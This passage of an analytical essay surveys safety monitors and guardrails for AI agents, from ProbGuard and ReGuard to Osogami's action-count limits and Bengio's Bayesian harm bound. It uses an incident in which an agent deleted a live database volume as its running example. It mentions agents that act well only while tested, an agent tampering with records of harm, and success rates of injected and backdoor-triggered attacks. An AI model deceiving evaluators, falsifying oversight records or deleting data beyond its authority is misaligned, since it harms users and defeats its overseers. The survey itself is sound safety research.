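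The monitor has one advantage over this rule. It typically raises its alarm when the agent reaches "mild", an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, so the agent can do some harmless work first. But the results give little evidence that the three variables help predict which runs will end badly. A version of the monitor that also used the previous risk level had the same detection and false-alarm rates, as one would expect if the predictions depended mostly on the task type.

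The violation counts are uncertain too, because the same kind of rules produced both the states and the labels. These rules record that an agent sent an e-mail after reading sensitive data, but not what the e-mail contained. An agent that removed every personal detail before sending would still count as having leaked data. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks, which was 100%.

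They also conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if nobody supervises it, because in their model the risk level never falls and every level below "violated" has some chance of rising. An agent at "critical" has a chance of only $0.93^{100}$, or about 0.07%, of avoiding a violation for 100 steps.

But the model has no state for a finished task, and almost half of the recorded runs ended without a violation. Suppose an agent at "critical" also had a 7% chance of finishing its task at each step. It would be equally likely to finish or to commit a violation first, so its chance of ever committing one would drop from 100% to 50%. Dhodapkar and Pishori accept that agents normally finish and stop, and that the practical concern is the risk within the expected length of a task.

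### Conditions taken from the safety rule

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, build the state from the rule that the agent has to follow. Suppose a household robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The rule contains three yes-or-no conditions, which Wang and colleagues call predicates:

- Is the stove on?
- Is the robot in the kitchen?
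- Have ten minutes passed?

The state is the list of answers, so there are at most eight states. An expert has to write the rule, but ProbGuard learns the transition probabilities by counting transitions in recorded runs. It adds one to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, so that those missing from the recordings do not get a probability of zero. While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the agent will never break the rule from its current state, and intervenes if this is below a threshold.

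The kitchen state is not Markov because it records whether ten minutes have passed, but not how many have. A robot that left one minute ago and a robot that left nine minutes ago are in the same state, though the second is much closer to breaking the rule. Adding a timer to the state fixes this. Wang and colleagues do this for traffic rules with deadlines, such as a rule that a car must start within ten seconds of a green light.

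The paper lists the Markov assumption as a primary threat to the validity of its results. Its statistical guarantee limits errors in the estimated probabilities, but it doesn't cover a state that omits something important. The experiments also did not meet the guarantee's conditions. They used 30 runs per task, but estimating the probability of staying safe to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks.

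In simulated household tasks, they compared stopping the agent with adding a warning to its context. The agent used GPT-4o-mini.

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn if it is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but it also prevented more than four-fifths of the tasks that would otherwise have been completed. Warning the agent led to fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks than stopping it at 0.5, so even an imperfect state can be useful if the agent can respond sensibly to an alarm.

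Wang and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated self-driving system without a language model. The method warned before every violation in seven scenarios. With the threshold at 0.3, there were no false alarms, and the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, came with the threshold at 0.7, but at that setting every safe run also triggered a false alarm.

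### A representation learned from text

A neural network can also learn what to keep from the agent's history. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) uses a network's encoding of the agent's recent observations and actions as the state, much like the latents that robots learn from camera images. The paper distinguishes the true state of the world from the text that the agent reads about it, and defines failure in terms of the world. For a shopping assistant, failure could mean that the user's bank balance falls below their monthly living costs.

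During training, a simulator measures how far the true state is from failure. A small language model learns from these measurements which actions will lead to failure later and what to do instead. The resulting guardrail, ReGuard, combines a safety critic with a backup policy and needs only text after training.

The encoding is Markov only if it keeps everything relevant from the recent past and nothing important happened earlier. Pandya and colleagues also note that one encoding can correspond to several states of the world. A cautious guardrail would then require all of these states to be safe, as with belief supports. Pandya and colleagues instead assume that the encoding picks out a single state, to keep the mathematics simple. For PocketOS, that would have meant assuming either that the volume was shared or that it wasn't, the kind of guess the agent reported making.

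In one test, an agent had to steer a simulated vehicle past obstacles using only a written description. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a controller that received the true state.

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| trained, with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, with text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training, with text | 39.5% | 59.4% |

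ReGuard came fairly close to the controller that had the true state. But the text gave the vehicle's position and heading and the angles and distances to the obstacles, which was almost everything that mattered. The test therefore shows that a network can represent a state described in words, but not what happens when the description leaves out a crucial fact. Even with this nearly complete description, ReGuard flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own backup policy then failed to recover.

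In a similar shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart's total below 50 dollars by removing at most five items, and it could read the prices on the page. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training.

In another test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by a language model. ReGuard was told the correct manoeuvre in advance, but 15.1% of runs failed with an ordinary driver and 46.5% failed with a driver who followed advice only if it sounded urgent. The state therefore included the driver's willingness to listen, which was hidden, as well as the car's position.

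Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs simulators with reliable safety signals, which many kinds of agent lack. Whoever builds such a simulator must decide which facts it contains. The network can find a good representation of those facts, but it cannot learn about a danger the simulator leaves out.

### Keeping the whole history

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, avoid having to choose by keeping everything. Their state consists of the user's request, all outputs and observations so far, and the total safety cost of the steps already taken. Like any full history, this state is Markov but almost never occurs twice, so there is no way to estimate transition probabilities by counting. The method samples possible outcomes instead:

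1. For a proposed action, generate 200 possible outputs with the agent's own language model.
2. Give each output a cost, using fixed rules and a second language model. Deleting things, using credentials and contacting outsiders are expensive.
3. Average the costliest 5% or so, with slightly more weight on the worst.
4. Allow the action if this average fits within the remaining budget. Otherwise, reject it and try another action. After about three failed attempts, end the run with a safe standard reply.

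Looking at the worst outcomes matters when harm is rare but severe. Suppose 190 of the 200 outputs have zero cost and the other ten have a cost of 60 each. The average cost over all outputs is 3, well within a budget of 20. But the average cost of the worst outputs is about 55, so the method rejects the action.

However, the samples are the language model's predictions, which may be wrong. If the model wrongly treats a volume as part of staging, probably none of the 200 outputs will mention the loss of live data. The cost rules might still have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because they classify every deletion as dangerous, but they would probably have stopped a harmless deletion too.

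Pan and colleagues tested the method mainly against attackers who try to make an agent misbehave. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over four language models.

| Attack | No defence | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| instructions hidden in the user's request | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| instructions hidden in text that the agent reads | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| a secret trigger planted beforehand | 85.2% | 35.2% |

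For the first kind of attack, removing the sequential state raised the attack's success rate from 45% to 57%. Replacing the average of the worst costs with an ordinary average raised it to 79%, which is no better than no defence. So the focus on rare, severe outcomes contributed more to the defence than the state did.

Pan and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 36.7% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents that use tools. This rate is 100% minus the share of tasks completed, so it counts tasks that the agent failed by itself as well as any harmless tasks that the method blocked. Even with no defence, when nothing can be blocked, the agent has a rate of 43.3%. The share of harmless tasks that the method blocks is therefore unknown.

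### Penalising impact instead of listing dangers

Another way to avoid listing unsafe states is to use an impact measure, which penalises an agent for changing what is possible afterwards. Osogami describes two main kinds. Reachability measures penalise the agent for making states harder to reach, and attainable utility measures penalise it for changing how well it could achieve goals other than its own.

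For attainable utility, the designer chooses a set of extra goals. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be how well the agent could achieve goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. A simple version of the penalty is

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

Suppose one of the extra goals is to look up a customer's booking, with a value of 1 if this is possible and 0 if not. Deleting the shared volume at PocketOS would change the value from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 1. Deleting a volume that only staging uses would leave the value at 1, so the penalty is 0. The measure penalises only the first deletion, even if nobody thought to mark "live database deleted" as a failure. It would also penalise the robot that breaks a vase and drives home, if one of the extra goals requires the vase.

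But the agent has to know whether the volume is shared in order to calculate the penalty. An agent that wrongly believes the volume is used only for staging will calculate a penalty of 0 and delete it. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the volume is shared, the expected penalty is 0.1, which may or may not be enough to stop it. Impact measures therefore help define unsafe states, but they do not solve the problem of observation.

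This is Osogami's main objection. He considers impact measures important for safety, but notes that their use is limited to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, and that little research covers cases where the agent sees only part of the state. He prefers to limit how many steps an agent may take on its own, since counting actions does not require observing the state.

Impact measures can also miss harm or penalise useful work. After an agent e-mails a confidential file to a stranger, it can still do nearly everything it could do before, so the penalty is small unless one of the extra goals concerns confidentiality. A payment that the user asked for may be penalised because it can be as irreversible as a mistaken one.

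According to daily.dev, Railway recovered the deleted data and now delays every deletion by 48 hours. The earlier state stays reachable during that time, whatever the agent believed about the volume, and the agent doesn't have to calculate reachability itself. This works for deletions on a single company's servers, but a delay can't undo a message that a recipient has already read.

### Building a model that is good enough

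The research programme known as guaranteed safe AI takes the opposite view from Osogami's. Its supporters hold that people, probably with the help of AI, can build models of the world that are adequate for proving an AI system safe. The programme has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which says which outcomes are acceptable;
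- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The world model supplies the MDP's states and transition probabilities, the specification defines the failure set, and the verifier bounds the probability of reaching that set.

Where the model's builders can't predict what will happen, they can include every outcome that might occur. As with shields for POMDPs, this makes the agent more cautious but does not invalidate a proof of safety. The model can also be small. To prevent the PocketOS deletion, a model would only have needed to record which environments use each volume and treat any volume with unknown uses as live. Computers already store much of the information that matters to an agent working on computer systems, so the claim that nobody can write down the state is too strong for such agents.

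The main objection is that a proof about a model may not hold for the real system if the model is wrong. If PocketOS had modelled its access tokens before the deletion, it would have listed this token as able only to add and remove domains, because the company believed that was all it could do. A verifier could then have proved, correctly within the model, that no agent holding the token could delete a volume. The statistical guarantee that Wang and colleagues use has the same weakness. Information from Railway's own systems would have prevented this mistake, but someone would have had to realise it was needed.

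People are harder to model than tokens. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that an AI system should remain safe for any conceivable human behaviour, because it will always be uncertain about what a person will do. They also report that engineers who made rigidly pessimistic assumptions about people have often built overly cautious machines. A common compromise is to state the conditions under which a guarantee holds. For systems that prevent aircraft collisions, these include limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack, which follow from how the aircraft is built. Nobody has comparable limits for what the recipient of an e-mail might do with it.

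## Judging sequences of actions without knowing the state

Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an AI agent may take in a row before a person has to step in. He would set the limit from experience with shorter runs, without using the state. His concern is existential risk, meaning human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. Nobody knows exactly which states lead to these outcomes, so nobody can write down a failure set or choose which features of the world to monitor. An agent's actions are much easier to record.

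### The argument step by step

Osogami calls a sequence of actions acceptable if its existential risk is low, and strongly acceptable if the risk is very low. His argument has six steps:

1. People design an agent's set of actions, so they can leave out any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining action is acceptable when the agent takes it in a normal state.
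2. A long sequence of such actions can still move the world into a state where an ordinary action becomes dangerous.
3. An MDP would deal with this by marking states or state-action pairs as unsafe, but in open-ended environments the state is too hard to define, represent or observe.
4. The latest state depends on the initial state and the actions since then, so one can judge those instead of the latest state-action pair.
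5. One can then drop the initial state by requiring the sequence to be acceptable from every state that normally occurs without the agent.
6. A sequence is acceptable if it is close enough to sequences that experience has shown to be strongly acceptable.

The fourth step follows from the definition of an MDP. Summing over all the states in between gives the probability of ending in state $s_T$:

$$P(s_T \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{T-1}) = \sum_{s_1, \ldots, s_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

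As an example of the fifth step, suppose the original delivery robot takes two actions and normally starts in the corridor or on the landing.

| Sequence | Risk of a fall from the corridor | Risk from the landing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow, slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fast, slow | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| slow, fast | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| fast, fast | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

A designer who tolerates no falls would allow only "slow, slow", and would not need to know where the robot starts. If the robot sometimes started on the ramp, every sequence would have a worst case of 1 and the rule would forbid them all. Which sequences are allowed therefore depends on which starting states count as normal.

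For the last step, Osogami mentions several ways to compare sequences, such as dynamic time warping, which can match two sequences of the same actions performed at different speeds. But he considers length the most widely applicable measure, especially for regulators. An agent may take $T$ actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of $T-1$ actions are strongly acceptable. If it hasn't finished after $T$ actions, it may consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

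### A known safe set, a distance and a margin

Osogami also gives a more general version. Let $g_0(z)$ be an unknown measure of danger, with the sequence $z$ acceptable exactly when $g_0(z) \le 0$. Let $d$ be a distance between sequences, and assume that danger changes no faster than distance:

$$|g_0(z) - g_0(z')| \le d(z, z')$$

Suppose we know from experience that every sequence in a set $Z_0$ has $g_0 \le -\varepsilon$, and so is safe by a margin of $\varepsilon$. Any sequence within distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them then has $g_0 \le -\varepsilon + \varepsilon = 0$ and is acceptable. A regulator would have to choose the known safe set, the distance and the margin. In Osogami's example, the known safe set is all sequences of up to 1,000 actions, the distance is the difference in length, and the margin is 1, so the agent may take 1,001 actions.

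Taken literally, this example assumes too much. Any two sequences of 1,000 actions are at distance 0, so the inequality implies that they are equally dangerous, even if one consists of reading 1,000 web pages and the other of sending 1,000 threatening e-mails.

It is enough to make the weaker assumption that $G(n)$, the danger of the worst sequence of $n$ actions, rises by at most 1 with each extra action. If $G(1000) \le -1$, then $G(1001) \le 0$, as Osogami wants. But this now requires evidence about the worst sequence of 1,000 actions, and experience is mostly of typical sequences.

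Osogami assumes that no single action causes a catastrophe from a strongly acceptable state, and that every sequence of $N-1$ actions leads to such a state. The second assumption is difficult to check by watching for harm during a run, because a run that ends at the top of the ten-cell ramp would look like a success. Evidence about short runs therefore has to include what happens long after they end. Osogami says that these assumptions need empirical support and do not hold for every set of actions.

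### Can designers exclude the dangerous actions?

The first premise is most plausible for existential risk. Almost no single action available to an office assistant would endanger humanity, and by this standard even the PocketOS deletion was acceptable. To use the same scheme against smaller disasters, a designer would have to exclude many more actions, including deleting a volume, because a volume that holds live data is a normal starting state.

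Even for existential risk, the premise is doubtful when an action has open-ended content. "Run this code" is one entry in a list of actions, but it covers everything a program can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to general-purpose tools, such as tools for controlling a browser or running arbitrary code, rose from 41% to 50%. The share that went to tools for changing something outside the agent, rather than reading or analysing data, rose from 27% to 65%.

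Osogami considers the set of actions well defined when developers build the agent. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent's action space as everything it can reach through its tools, its permissions and the systems it can talk to. These can change while the agent runs, as they did when the PocketOS agent found an access token. Agents can also help make new tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the tool servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

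Osogami replies that an agent is not yet fit for deployment if its action space is so open-ended that nobody can ensure the safety of its individual actions. The argument holds under this condition, but the condition would rule out most agents that can run arbitrary code.

Open-ended actions also make length hard to measure. An agent can write a script that sends 1,000 e-mails and run it as a single action. Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible effects, such as requests to other systems, and ignoring internal steps such as generating individual words. A counter at the mail server would then record 1,000 actions. But he leaves the definition of length to developers, who have an incentive to choose one that makes their agents' runs look short, so a regulator would have to check the definition as carefully as the limit.

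### What a list of actions leaves out

The formula in the fourth step treats the actions as fixed in advance. Real agents choose each action after seeing the results of earlier ones, which can change the risk completely.

Take again the robot with two landings that look the same, where the wrong speed causes a fall one time in five. It drives slowly down the corridor and then uses its perfect "look" action to find out which landing it is on. Compare three ways of using that information:

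| Robot | On the plain landing | On the landing with the door | Risk of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | look, slow | look, fast | 0 |
| ignores what it sees | look, then toss a coin | look, then toss a coin | 0.10 |
| perverse | look, fast | look, slow | 0.20 |

All three robots produce "slow, look, slow" in half of their runs and "slow, look, fast" in the other half, so no rule about sequences of actions can distinguish them. The formula gives both sequences a risk of 0.10, which is too high for the careful robot and too low for the perverse one. Requiring safety from every normal starting state doesn't help, since all three start in the corridor.

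The underestimate is the more serious error for Osogami's purpose, because he worries about agents that wait until their supervisors are not paying attention. A limit on length doesn't depend on the formula, because it allows or forbids all sequences of a given length together. But the limit then has to be low enough for an agent that uses its observations in the worst way, and the same limit applies to an agent that uses them carefully. Osogami compares his setting to an MDP without observations, for which even finding a perfectly safe sequence of limited length is NP-hard.

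*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes a related proposal that keeps more information. It applies rules to an agent's whole path, which records the type, input and output of every step. Such a rule could distinguish driving fast after seeing the door from driving fast after seeing that there is no door.

### Forgetting the starting state

Osogami acknowledges that requiring safety from every normal start may seem too cautious, but answers that the start may not matter much in practice. If an MDP is ergodic, its state probabilities settle to the same long-run values wherever it began. He concedes that ergodicity rarely holds in the real world, but defends dropping the initial state as "a practical and tractable compromise".

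This concession matters more than he suggests. An ergodic system, in the usual sense, can get from any state to any other, so it has no irreversible states. An existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition. The delivery robot isn't ergodic either, because it always ends up in "fallen" from the ramp and never does from the goal. So ergodicity doesn't justify ignoring the start in the cases the proposal is about. The fifth step has to rest on the strict requirement alone, and someone has to decide which states are normal without being able to describe them fully.

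### Collecting the evidence

An agent with ten possible actions has $10^{20}$ possible sequences of 20 steps. Testing a billion of them per second would take about 3,000 years. Evidence that "all sequences" of some length are safe can therefore only come from a sample, which depends on the agents that people happened to run. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while it works. A new model may produce sequences that no earlier model produced, even within the old length limit. This is a problem for Osogami's rule, which he wants to apply regardless of how developers build their agents.

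Catastrophes are also supposed to be extremely rare. If 3,000 independent runs pass without one, we can be 95% confident only that the risk per run is below about 0.1%, which is far too high if the catastrophe is human extinction. Osogami warns that an agent may recognise a test, or behave well until a date by which its developers will have deployed it. Such an agent would build up a clean record with short sequences. A limit would still restrict what it could do in a single run after that date, an advantage over relying on tests alone.

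Osogami suggests raising the limit gradually. People would use an acceptable length for a while and, if nothing went wrong, reclassify it as strongly acceptable. Going from 10 actions to 1,000 one action at a time, with a week of observation for each increase, would take 990 weeks, or about 19 years. A regulator could instead define the distance so that a margin of 1 allows the length to double, and would then need only seven rounds, but would have to assume in each round that twice as many actions are hardly more dangerous.

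Osogami acknowledges that his approach will slow the growth of autonomy and writes that this is intentional. He also presents it as a baseline for further research, to be used alongside other rules. His argument for caution is reasonable, since longer runs give an agent more ways to cause harm, but it is much weaker as a way to find out which length is safe.

### How a limit would fit current agents

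Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works for a median of about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Although these figures measure time rather than the number of actions, they suggest that a fairly generous limit on actions would interrupt only the longest uses.

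The longest runs are likely to become more important. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold per year. Task length here means the time a person needs, so the number of steps an agent needs may grow more slowly. Even so, a limit that rises by one action per round of evidence would soon rule out much of what agents can do.

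It is also unclear how much the person at the end of each run would notice. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, so they are still paying attention. But they are checking whether the work is going well, and by Osogami's third premise, nobody can reliably check whether the world is still in a normal state. If the person misses a problem and lets the agent take another $T$ actions, two permitted runs of $T$ actions become one untested run of $2T$.

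A shield can easily enforce the limit by blocking action number $T+1$, which would complete a bad prefix. Osogami suggests that agents count their own actions and shut down at the limit, with legal penalties for developers who break the rules. It would be safer for a separate program to keep the count. Stopping can also do harm, for example if an agent has switched off a backup system to repair it and runs out of actions before switching it on again. A designer could reserve the last few actions for leaving the system in a safe condition.

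Under the proposal, developers would give a regulator a list of the actions the agent may take, the agent's action limit and how actions count towards it, and evidence that sequences under the limit are safe. Agents that control physical devices could have different limits from those that only produce text or images. When several agents work together, the regulator would limit the size of their joint action graph, which records whose results each action used. Otherwise a developer could avoid the limit by splitting a run of 10,000 actions among 100 agents. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up collaborating by chance.

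Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose limiting properties of the model itself instead of counting its actions. They would use the model's internal activity to measure how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. Developers could then reduce these properties, and regulators could set upper limits on them. This approach would avoid having to define an action, but Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested it.

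### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) leaves out the state but keeps the agent's observations, which Osogami also leaves out. The agent judges its options by the full history of its actions, observations and rewards, and can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human. It could in principle copy what the mentor did in the same state, but in a complex environment the same state hardly ever recurs.

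The agent starts with a collection of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from the history so far. It gives every model a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the models in order of weight until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of the total, such as 95%. Call this set $M_t$.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst case among these models:

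$$\pi_t = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in M_t} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

   where $V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$ is the future reward that model $\nu$ predicts for policy $\pi$ after history $h_{<t}$.
3. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn.
4. If this exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random positive amount, or if the worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its policy.

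Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event for the first time. Let $E$ be an event that has not happened, and let $w(\mu_E)$ be the initial weight of a model that matches the real world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The probability that the agent never brings about $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1 - \frac{1 - \beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

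The proof uses the fact that, until $E$ happens, the gloomy model makes exactly the same predictions as the true one, so no observation can favour the true model over it. The true model's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so the gloomy model's weight is also unlikely to do so before $E$ happens. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the gloomy model therefore stays in $M_t$, and any policy that would cause $E$ at the next step has a worst case of zero. The agent then prefers another policy, or defers to the mentor if every policy has a worst case of zero.

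For PocketOS, $E$ could be "the agent asks Railway to delete this volume". Nobody has to know that the volume holds live data, or even that deletions can be dangerous. Unlike an ordinary list of failures, this covers dangers that the designer never thought of.

The same property makes the agent wary of harmless novelties. It would hesitate just as much before deleting a volume that only staging uses. If the mentor has already deleted other volumes, then "the agent deletes a volume" has a precedent, and only the deletion of this particular volume is unprecedented. A model that singles out one volume may have started with a very low weight, in which case its guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If $w(\mu_E)$ is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs $\beta = 0.99999$. At $\beta = 0.95$ the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

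Cohen and Hutter prove that, despite its pessimism, the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much as the other, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

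These results hold only in the limit, so the agent may first need the mentor for a very long time. The agent's models must also include the true world, which requires a collection that is, in general, too large for any computer to handle. The theorem also has an exception for whatever the mentor chooses, and a mentor who shared PocketOS's mistaken belief about the token might have seen no danger in letting the agent use it.

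### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the narrower question of how likely a proposed action is to cause harm in the present context. It doesn't assume that the agent observes a Markov state. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, the system weighs theories of the world against everything it has observed, but each theory also gives a probability of harm. A guardrail rejects the action if an upper bound on the true probability of harm is too high.

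Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who is right. The highest estimate on the committee is certain not to be too low, but it may come from a member whose theory is wildly implausible. The bound therefore uses only theories that are plausible enough. A theory qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the more probable theories. Let $I_t^\alpha$ be the set of these theories at time $t$, and let $P(i^*)$ be the weight that the true theory had at the start. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

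$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I_t^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

for every context and at every time.

Suppose an agent assigns 97% probability to the theory that only staging uses a volume and 3% to the theory that the live system uses it too. Deleting the volume is harmless under the first theory and certain to cause harm under the second, so the average probability of harm is 3%. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the second theory qualifies, the bound is 1 and the guardrail rejects the deletion. With $\alpha = 0.05$, only the first theory qualifies, the bound is 0 and the deletion goes ahead. If the true theory started with a weight of 0.25, the guarantee holds with a probability of almost 92% for $\alpha = 0.02$ and almost 80% for $\alpha = 0.05$. In practice, nobody knows the true theory's starting weight, so choosing $\alpha$ is partly guesswork.

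A simpler bound holds if the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. After enough data, it is sufficient to look at the theory with the highest product of weight and probability of harm. But Bengio and colleagues consider that condition unrealistic because an agent's own choices change what it observes.

They tested the guardrails on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and the agent has to learn which features raise the reward. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends, so seeking higher rewards leads the agent towards the most dangerous options. Each game lasted at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

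With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the bound to a simple average, unless a formal guarantee is important enough to accept losing a lot of reward.

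Even a guardrail that was given the true theory let many agents die when it accepted a 10% risk per action. Twenty-five actions at that risk carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion. This supports Osogami's point that a sequence of actions can be intolerable even if each action is tolerable on its own. A risk budget for the whole run would help, as it did for the delivery robot.

The method does not need a written safety rule, but the system has to learn about harm from data, which can mislead it. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when someone records it. The two agree as long as the records are accurate. If an agent tampers with the records, the evidence starts to favour the second theory, under which no harm has occurred. Bengio and colleagues point out that both theories stay in the plausible set until the first failure if $\alpha$ is small enough. If the first theory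 counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

Several problems must be solved before anyone could use the bound with a language-model agent. Calculating the weights exactly is infeasible, and a neural network that approximates them will make errors that an agent might learn to exploit. Some theories will keep predicting harm from harmless actions however much data the system collects. To limit the resulting overcaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's work.
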